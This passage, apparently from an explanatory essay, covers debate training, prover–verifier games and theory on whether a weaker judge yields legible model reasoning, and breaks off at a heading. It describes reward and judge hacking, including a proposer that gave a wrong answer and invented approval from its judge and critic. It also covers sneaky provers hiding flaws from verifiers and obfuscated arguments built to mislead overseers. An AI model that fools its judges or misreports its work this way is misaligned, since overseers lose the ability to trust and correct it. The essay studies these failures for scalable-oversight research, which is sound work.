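# Whether debate training with a weaker judge makes model reasoning more legible

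## Debate, the weaker judge and what counts as legible reasoning

Debate is a method for training AI systems in which two models argue against each other and a judge's verdict determines how much reward each one gets. The models are usually large language models (programs that generate text), and the judge is a person or a model less capable at the task than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that people cannot check directly. One hope is that debaters will learn to write simple, clear arguments that are easy to check, because they must convince a weaker judge while an opponent attacks every weak step, but the concern is that they may instead learn to write arguments that only appear to have these qualities.

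### From verdict to reward

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objections down to a claim simple enough to settle, rather than compare all the world's destinations. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. They also offer an argument from complexity theory for how far a limited judge could get.

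In some recent experiments, one debater, the proposer, offers a solution and the other, the critic, attacks it (several papers call them Alice and Bob). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this version at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, a smaller model, reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gives it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both debaters under different prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts that model's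 weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make text that earned a high reward more probable. The judge's weights stay fixed.

Debate training changes a model's weights, unlike the debates that people stage between finished models to get a better answer to a single question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they would keep only the proposer's first response. The critic is there to make the reward accurate, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's first response is correct. The user would therefore read the solution without a critique, so the solution has to be legible by itself.

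This reward has no term for clarity. The judge rules only on the final answer, so clear writing increases the reward only when it changes votes. However, Kenton and colleagues also prompted the proposer to make its reasoning "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow". A clear solution from such a run is therefore weak evidence that the reward produced the clarity, since the instruction was there from the first step.

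Training may not find a good winning strategy even if one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a judge whose behaviour the debaters already know. When the debaters have to learn from verdicts, a few wrong verdicts can, in some cases, cause a much larger number of mistakes, which is a concern when the judge is deliberately weak.

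### Why the judge is weaker

The weak judge stands in for people overseeing models more capable than they are. Researchers call the problem of giving a useful training signal for work that the overseer could neither do nor reliably check scalable oversight. It is hard to study directly because researchers can't score answers that nobody can check. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual workaround, called sandwiching. Experimenters pick questions whose answers experts already know, give them to a non-expert judge, and measure how close debate brings that judge to expert performance.

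There are two common ways to make a judge weaker. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld information by having human judges rule on questions about short stories that only the debaters had read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested judges that had the same information as the debaters but less ability, on the grounds that the gap between people and superhuman systems will extend to reasoning. Only the second kind of weakness has much to do with legible reasoning, because a judge who can't do the algebra needs an argument in steps small enough to follow, while a judge who hasn't read the story needs the right quotation.

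In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the judge was modestly weaker than the proposer. It could solve about 66% of the problems by itself, while debate-trained proposers peaked at about 75%. The two models also had similar architectures and training data, which Kenton and colleagues list as a difference from people overseeing superhuman systems. If the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds widely, a model may be a poor substitute for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this less of a problem because they expect older models to judge newer ones in practice, with people writing the rules and auditing the results.

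### Consultancy, RLAIF and RLVR

Experimenters test what the opponent adds by comparing debate with training or judging that has no opponent. In consultancy, a single model or person argues to the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where raters who can't tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. Their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added an "open" form in which the consultant chooses its side, and they concede that the earlier form is probably an easy baseline to beat.

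Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model judge to supply the reward. Debate with a model judge is strictly a kind of RLAIF, but in the mathematics experiment the name refers to the baseline, which is the same game without the critic. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one. It serves as an approximate ceiling, but it cannot be used for the tasks debate is meant for, because they have no answer key.

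Reward hacking means earning more reward while doing the intended task no better, or worse. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. In one transcript from the RLAIF baseline, the problem describes a boss who puts letters 1 to 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may have been typed before lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which went on to include made-up approval from the judge and the critic and a remark that its reasoning has to be "exceptionally legible (done)".

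### A worked example

The sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99 is 2,500. Suppose a proposer has to convince a judge who could not work this out alone. Consider three solutions the proposer might give.

- (a) There are 50 odd numbers from 1 to 99. They pair off from the two ends (1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on), each pair making 100, so their average is 50. The sum is 50 × 50 = 2,500.
- (b) By symmetry the series reduces to a perfect square. The sum is therefore 2,500.
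- (c) The odd numbers go up in steps of 2. From 1 to 99 is a distance of 98, and 98 ÷ 2 = 49, so there are 49 terms. The first and last average 50, and so does the whole series. The sum is 49 × 50 = 2,450.

Solution (c) is wrong but reads at least as well as (a). A good critic would point out that 98 ÷ 2 counts the gaps between the terms, not the terms themselves. The numbers 1, 3, 5, for example, span a distance of 4, which makes two gaps but three terms. The series therefore has 50 terms, not 49. A spurious critique would say that the proof is incomplete and not rigorous enough. The same critique could be made of any of the three solutions, and even for (b), where it would be true, it would not be a reason to reject the answer 2,500.

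### Four properties that "legible" runs together

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use "legibility" to cover two properties of reasoning, being clear and being easy to check. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score legibility from 0 to 4 by whether a person can follow the text, and they deliberately allow confused or mistaken reasoning to get full marks. On their scale (c) would earn a 4, whereas Kirchner and colleagues would treat a reader's acceptance of (c) as evidence that legibility has failed. So it helps to consider separately whether a text is short, clear, checkable and faithful.

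Shortness is the easiest property to measure and the least informative. Solution (b) is the shortest of the three, but it gives the judge nothing to check. A list of all fifty running totals (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 2,500) would be tedious, but anyone who can add could verify it.

A text is clear if the reader can follow each step and see how it is supposed to lead to the next. A clear text can still be wrong, and the reader can still miss the error, as (c) shows.

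Roughly, a text is checkable if the reader would accept it when it is right but would not accept a similar text that is wrong. Checkability therefore depends on the reader as well as the writing. A judge who counts the terms will accept (a) and reject (c), but one who accepts "98 ÷ 2 = 49" without counting will find both convincing, and the clear prose won't help that judge tell them apart. Text can also be checkable without being clear to people, since a program can verify a formal proof that hardly anyone can read.

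The good critique replaces a hard check (whether the solution is right) with an easy one (how many terms there are in 1, 3, 5). The judge now rules correctly on (c), although (c) is no more legible than before. A fall in the judge's error rate during a debate can come entirely from the critic, so it does not by itself measure the proposer's clarity.

An explanation is faithful if it reports how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts this with plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computation that produced the output. A model might retrieve 2,500 from memory and write solution (a) afterwards. The solution would then be unfaithful but just as easy to check, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call "verifiability without transparency" in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.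 The explanation "2,500, recalled from memory" could be faithful, short and clear, yet give the judge no way to test it. A faithful explanation can also be long and unclear, for example if it records fifty false starts.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that an explanation that seems unfaithful may only be incomplete, and a three-step solution is bound to leave things out. Faithfulness and legibility also tend to occur together in practice. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training aimed only at faithfulness also raised legibility scores, by 1.5 points on average. But this correlation doesn't justify inferring one property from the other, especially when training rewards persuasion.

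### The visible solution and the reasoning trace

Current models often write a long reasoning trace before they answer. This trace is separate from the visible solution, which the judge and the opponent read. Both DeepMind experiments kept the trace private. In the 2026 experiment, the trace directly affected the reward only when a debater failed to produce one in the required format and received −1. Training still changes the trace, because the same weights generate both texts, but it doesn't reward the trace for being readable or true.

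The two texts can differ by design. In one stress test Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its hidden section, choose an error, and then write a visible solution that was rigorous and well explained everywhere else. With the odd numbers, the trace would contain 2,500 and the judge would read (c). (Further training pushed the proposer back towards correct answers.)

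Reading the trace would not answer every question either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found that model judges reading a perfectly readable trace often could not tell which steps had affected the answer.

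### Three questions

Whether debate training makes reasoning more legible is therefore three questions, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

The training rewards clarity if proposers that write like (a) win more often than those that write like (b) or (c), and if proposers' solutions become more like (a) during training. Testing this requires examining the solutions themselves, while allowing for prompts that explicitly ask for clarity.

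Clearer reasoning should help a weaker reader accept correct solutions more often and reject incorrect ones more often. A style that makes both more convincing is a failure. Most debate experiments report the proposer's accuracy and the judge's error rate, but better mathematics or sharper critiques can improve both measures without making the reasoning clearer. The cleanest test would give readers the solutions without any critiques.

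No verdict on the visible solution can show whether the clear text reflects the model's real reasoning, because (a) is equally convincing whether the model paired off the terms or remembered the total. The evidence has to come from the reasoning trace, or from experiments that change what the model reads or writes and check whether its answer changes.

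## Theory: when an opponent makes a clear argument the winning strategy

The theory of debate is mainly about when a limited judge can pick the right side, and it bears on legibility indirectly. An honest debater wins by leading the judge to a claim the judge can check, so it has a reason to write arguments that break down into checkable claims. Whether it also has a reason to write clearly depends on how the judge treats arguments it can't follow and how often the opponent finds the flaw in a bad argument.

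### How a dispute shrinks to one checkable claim

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. In a small version, the proposer is asked how many primes there are below 16 and answers seven, but the right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The proposer then has to split its count between the two halves of the range. The critic picks the half it disputes, and the proposer has to split its count for that half in the same way.

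- The proposer claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The critic disputes the three.
- The proposer claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The critic disputes the two.
- The proposer claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. The critic disputes the second claim.
- The proposer has to choose between 14 and 15, and picks 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for the critic.

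The two smaller counts have to add up to the larger one, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. Doubling the range adds only one round. A debate about the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a range too large for any computer to go through, takes 100 rounds. The judge still only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end.

The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be the judge's procedure for ruling on a statement, and suppose it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge who answers questions alone with such a procedure can handle the class P. A judge who checks a single argument that someone else found can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters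 taking turns, the proposer can force a win on question *q* exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The proposer can open with a statement such that, whatever the critic replies, the proposer has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

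This theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". They ran a small image experiment and left other testing to later work.

The theorem doesn't address clarity, either, though a related theorem for prover–verifier games does address checkability. At the end of the debate about primes, the judge knows that 15 isn't prime and that the proposer's answer was wrong, but still doesn't know how many primes there are below 16. Irving and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which is whether the free functor from sets to groups is unique, given that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique.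 Someone who doesn't know what a functor is could still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

### What would make clarity pay

The judge's ruling is the step that matters for clarity. An honest proposer gains from using small steps and explicit terms to reach a claim the judge will rule on correctly, while a dishonest one gains from keeping the dispute away from any such claim. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, both debaters will tell the truth "in the most convincing manner possible". But the most convincing argument will be the clearest only if the judge finds clear arguments more convincing than obscure ones.

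An example with invented numbers shows how clarity can help a correct argument and hurt a flawed one. Suppose the judge accepts a correct argument with probability 0.9 if it is clear and 0.6 if it is obscure. If the argument is flawed, the critic exposes the flaw with probability 0.8 when the argument is clear and 0.3 when it is obscure, and the judge then rejects the argument. If the critic misses the flaw, the judge treats the argument like a correct one. A flawed argument therefore wins with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if it is clear and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 if it is obscure.

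With these numbers, a proposer should write clearly if its argument is correct and obscurely if the argument is flawed. If it can't tell which, it should write clearly as long as it is right more than about 44% of the time. The proposer does best when it is both right and clear, which is the outcome advocates of debate want.

Now suppose that obscure arguments impress the judge, who accepts them with probability 0.95 unless the critic exposes a flaw. Nothing else changes.

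| Argument | Clear | Obscure, judge discounts it | Obscure, it impresses the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Flawed | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.665 |

Obscurity is now the better strategy in both cases, even though the critic is as good as before. So clarity is the better strategy only if the judge is sufficiently less likely to accept arguments it cannot follow. Correct arguments do better when clear as long as the judge's acceptance rate for obscure arguments that the critic hasn't exposed is below 0.90. For flawed arguments, writing clearly and hoping the critic misses the flaw would be better only if that rate fell below about 0.26.

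In this calculation, the critic makes clarity informative about whether an argument is correct. Without a critic, and with the judge's original rates of 0.9 and 0.6, clear writing would still win more often, but it would help flawed arguments as much as correct ones. With the critic, if half of all arguments are correct, about 83% of the clear arguments that the judge accepts are correct, compared with 59% of the obscure ones it accepts.

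An opponent might also make the judge less likely to accept an obscure argument. If a critic wrongly objects that a step doesn't follow, the judge can easily dismiss the objection when the step is there to inspect, but may well believe it when the argument is obscure. This seems the most direct way for an opponent to reward an honest proposer for writing clearly, but it depends on how judges respond to bad criticism, which the theorems don't cover.

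The rules of debate can also penalize some kinds of unclear writing. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes tests of the 2018 protocol with human debaters and judges, in which dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, which saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement and lets the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't tailor its answers. A deliberately vague debater must then either commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself in front of the judge.

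### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found one problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which nearly every step is correct and the few false ones are very hard to locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but not where the argument fails.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is known to have smaller prime factors, although nobody has published them. The honest debater argues that it has such factors by citing a test that identifies composite numbers and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

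1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater presumably can't reliably tell which. If it could, it could repeat the question with different values of X until it found a factor, and factoring numbers of this size is believed to be intractable. So it can only object that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can make the same objection to the proof that the test works.

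Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed in a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following the proof. They were more worried by arguments about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that sub-claim in the same way, and so on, until it either reaches something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

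These arguments are dangerous for legibility because each step can be short and clear. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the debaters and judge have time to examine 20 chosen at random. They have a 2% chance of finding the flaw. In the calculation above, the judge would accept this argument as often as other clear writing unless the flaw was found, so it would win with probability 0.98 × 0.9, or about 0.88, only slightly less than the 0.90 for a correct argument. If instead the conclusion would hold unless at least 200 of the 1,000 steps were false, checking 20 at random would find a false step in a bad argument about 99% of the time.

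Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees for comparison, which already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

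Looking for arguments that differ from the debater's own reasons for its answer doesn't help either, because an honest argument may differ from them too. An expert may rely on concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, and then has to construct a separate argument for the layperson. That argument may be so unwieldy that the expert would struggle to find an error in it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could prove to that standard, in reasonable time, to a layperson who checks each step. A judge who rejects everything it can't follow would reject the claims that experts are justifiably confident in but can't prove this way.

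They conclude that debaters with limited computing power can only establish conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a single written proof is enough for a checker that can make random choices. This class is much more limited than PSPACE. They point out that if the judge's side can check enough steps to be safe, it could just have both debaters write out their whole proofs and run a checker over them.

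The evidence for obfuscated arguments comes from people arguing about physics. It shows that such arguments can be built, but not how often trained models would build them. Irving thinks later experiments have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so a debate experiment that reports no obfuscation is only weak evidence that training avoids it.

### Letting the proposer write out every step

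One reply is to restrict debate to arguments that the honest side can feasibly write out, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does. The paper assumes that some procedure would give the right answer, and that people could judge each of its steps but would take far too long to carry it out. The proposer carries it out instead and records every step. The critic points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step.

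In the earlier example of summing the odd numbers from 1 to 99, if the proposer has to list the running totals and wants to end at 2,450 instead of 2,500, some total in its list will not equal the previous one plus the next odd number. The critic can find that total by going through the list, which takes about as much work as writing it. The critic then gives the judge the total's position, and the judge checks it with one addition.

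The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The 2018 theorem did not limit the honest debater's work, which might include counting all the primes below 2¹⁰⁰. In the 2023 version, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that secures the larger expected payoff within a fixed time limit, even if its opponent has no such limit. Training may still fail to find that strategy.

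*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and co-authors, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read. It breaks the computation into elementary operations, each combining two bits (zeros or ones) into one. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the critic either accepts the whole record or names one operation. The judge reads the critic's choice, the claimed result of that operation, and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* operations, this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. With about a million operations (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 bits to identify the operation and 3 to check it.

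Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help with flaws that a real critic couldn't find. The number of bits also doesn't measure the time a person would need to understand them.

These results are mixed for legibility. The rules force the proposer to show every step, and even a weak judge can check any one of them. But the resulting text is enormous and unclear. A list of running totals, for example, proves that the sum is 2,500 without explaining why it is a square number. The judge also has little to do only because the critic has already found the step to check. If a developer discards the critic after training, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose, a user who wants to check the solution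 has to read all of it.

An argument can also mislead even though no single step is wrong. Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that if a simulation includes random events, a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are each plausible but very improbable together. For example, one coin toss that comes up heads is unremarkable, but ten in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024. A judge who checks one step in isolation would not notice anything odd. The 2023 protocols extend to random processes under additional conditions.

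The approach also needs a human-checkable procedure short enough for the proposer to complete. A model might quickly recognise the answer to a question using concepts it learned in training, even though spelling it out in steps that people can check would take more computation than any computer could perform. The proposer then has to leave parts of the argument implicit and expand only those the critic disputes, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

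### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a game for this harder case. The critic no longer has to say where the flaw is. It becomes an estimator, which states how likely it thinks each part of the argument is to be true, while the proposer becomes the prover. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, set out the steps:

1. The prover makes a claim.
2. The prover breaks it down into sub-claims.
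3. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability it thinks is badly wrong.
5. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until it reaches something simple enough for the judge to settle.

The prover gains by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong. In the RSA-2048 argument, the estimator can't determine whether the false claim is the one about factors below X or the one about factors above X, so it might give each a probability of one half. It can determine that they aren't both true, so it doesn't accept the conclusion. To gain, the prover would have to pick the claim whose probability is too low, but it can't identify that claim either, so its inability to find the flaw, which protected it in ordinary debate, is now a disadvantage.

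However, the same rule can hurt an honest prover. Suppose its argument consists of 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99. If the estimator treats them as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it rejects a correct conclusion. The prover can object to any estimate, but it gains little by doing so because each is off by only 0.01.

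The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not greatly change the probability of the claim they support. A chain of 100 necessary steps is unstable, but a conclusion with several independent lines of support is more stable because a little doubt about one of them barely changes the conclusion's probability. To support its answer for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, a prover could pair off the terms, as in solution (a) of the earlier example, and separately show that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², which gives 50² = 2,500.

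If training worked as the theory intends, provers would learn to give redundant arguments. This would probably help a weak reader, who could miss the point of one derivation and still follow another. But redundant arguments need not be short or clear, and redundancy would be hard to achieve in much of mathematics, where one false step can invalidate an entire proof.

Irving stresses another requirement, called A-provability: the prover must know how to answer the claims correctly. Without it, stability would be easy to get and nearly worthless. Mathematicians can re-encode a problem so that much independent evidence bears on every answer, but a model that knew the answer to the original problem might not know how to answer the re-encoded claims.

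The protocol deals with a dishonest prover who hides a flaw that the prover itself can't locate. However, it disadvantages honest provers whose only arguments are long and fragile, and nobody knows how many important questions have only such arguments. Guan and Hou tried to train small models to play the game, but the training did not produce the honest behaviour that the theory predicts.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

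All of these protocols end with a judge ruling on something simple. If the judge makes occasional random mistakes, repeating the question or asking several judges will help. Systematic mistakes are worse because debaters can learn where they occur. Irving and colleagues gave the example of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy, but this helps little if the judges share the bias.

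UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has proposed a way to build such errors into the theory. It treats the human judge as a function *H* that returns an answer to each question *x*, and assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ:

Pr[*H* is wrong on *x*] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

Nobody knows which questions the judge will get wrong. The proposed remedy lets the critic choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any others. The proposer can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of judge errors of that size. An argument that depends on a single answer will usually fail because the critic can change that answer, so the proposer needs redundant support, as it does with stability.

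μ is hard to choose because a judge might be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters in training have an incentive to seek out the other 1%. In the example of the odd numbers, suppose the judge always accepts "98 ÷ 2 = 49, so there are 49 terms". This mistake would rarely matter on ordinary questions. But a proposer that discovered it could steer many problems towards counting the terms of a series, and the judge would then be wrong most of the time. UK AISI warns that debate could concentrate on such an "alien distribution" of questions, and that low error rates on ordinary questions would then offer no protection.

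It is also unclear how to measure ε for questions that have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion below the proposal was to compare the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams who have more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then reduce it slightly, which would base the safety margin on what keeps debate useful to developers. A commenter also objected that the answers relevant to any one question may be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that the critic could overturn every one of them. The proposer could then win only with a proof that didn't need the judge's help.

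A clearer argument solves these problems with the judge only if the judge's mistakes come from confusion. A judge who is confused by long sentences or missing steps will do better with solution (a) than with (b). A judge who holds a false belief will accept a clear argument that relies on it and may reject one against it. The debaters' rewards don't indicate which kind of judge they have, because the rewards depend only on which arguments win.

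Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from methods that depend on human institutions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, debated scalable oversight with Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. This dispute is broader than whether a weak judge can tell good arguments from bad ones, and the theorems can't resolve it because they assume a good enough judge without showing whether any institution could provide one.

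## Prover–verifier games: solutions trained to be checked by a small model

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether training with a weak judge produces text that a weak reader can check, which the theorems about debate can't show. Using a game related to debate, they trained a large model to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check, then had people judge the solutions under a time limit. Training the large model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder for people to judge. Training it against the small model as well avoided this but made the large model less accurate.

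### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. A verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question but is too limited to do so alone. A more capable prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. When the correct answer is yes, both players want the same outcome, so the prover should send evidence the verifier can confirm. When it is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier, which has to learn which messages to reject.

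In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether the plus sign in a picture of 10 × 10 squares was a particular colour, but it could look at only part of the picture. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign. If there was no plus sign of the right colour, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and answered no. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. A second verifier, trained with a prover whose objective was always the correct answer, rejected no false claims, presumably because its training had never required it to check.

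The order in which the players commit to their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by revealing nothing about the answer. If the verifier first commits to accepting only real proofs, the prover does best by supplying a proof whenever one exists. In debate training the judge also commits first, since its weights are fixed, but nobody has chosen its judging rule to withstand the debaters' best replies.

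The verifier in this game reads one message and can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this restricts the game to problems in NP, whereas debate or a longer exchange between one prover and one verifier can reach PSPACE. They also show that an equilibrium no longer guarantees a reliable way of checking once the players can use a wider range of strategies. The one-message limit matters less for legibility, because a user who reads a finished solution without a critic is in the same position as this verifier.

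### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to written solutions instead of yes-or-no questions. They define a prover as checkable by a particular verifier if it meets two conditions.

- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

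Either condition is easy to meet alone. A verifier that accepts everything satisfies completeness if the prover is always right, and one that rejects everything is sound. In the earlier odd-number example, a verifier that accepts solution (c), which miscounts the terms, is not sound, however clearly the prover writes.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers could be any function from problems to solutions, the game in which the verifier commits first would have an equilibrium if and only if both conditions could be met. Language models cover far fewer functions, and training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Since neither models nor people check solutions perfectly, the experiments measure looser versions of the conditions: how often the prover is right, how well the verifier tells the prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, and how much training another prover needs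 before it can fool the verifier.

### One round of training

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth as much compute as pretraining the prover. Both also had light training on mathematics, including derivations written by people. The problems came from a standard set of grade-school word problems, to which the team added 100,000 synthetic ones. Every problem had a known answer, and the prover and verifier trained on separate halves of the set.

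One model plays two provers under different prompts. The helpful prover should solve the problem correctly and convince the verifier. The sneaky prover should slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and still convince the verifier. A round then goes as follows:

1. The verifier starts again from its original weights. It reads pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score correct ones above incorrect ones. These solutions come from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
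2. The prover also starts again from its original weights. It gets a problem and a role, and writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores each one, and a program checks whether the final answer is correct.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the prover for thousands of steps on a reward that combines the verifier's score with correctness. The verifier stays fixed during this phase.
4. Solutions from the new prover, including the sneaky ones that worked, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

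For the reward, let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. Let *c* be +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is

*R* = *c* × *V′* if *V′* > 0, and *R* = −1 otherwise.

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so that the average is 1.5. The rewards would be:

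| Solution | *V′* | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect, score 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, score 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, score 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution that scored 1 earns less than the incorrect one that scored 2. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately designed the reward to put being convincing ahead of being correct. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, by giving a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't match the prover's role. The helpful and sneaky provers then drifted into different styles, and a tiny classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training. A verifier can then do well by recognising the style instead of looking for errors, which puts little pressure on the prover to make its steps checkable.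 With the reward in the table, the classifier separated the two provers almost perfectly by the end of an early round, but did little better than chance by the last round.

A solution counts as correct whenever its final answer is right, even if a step is faulty. Only the verifier's score can discourage solutions with faulty steps that reach the right answer.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

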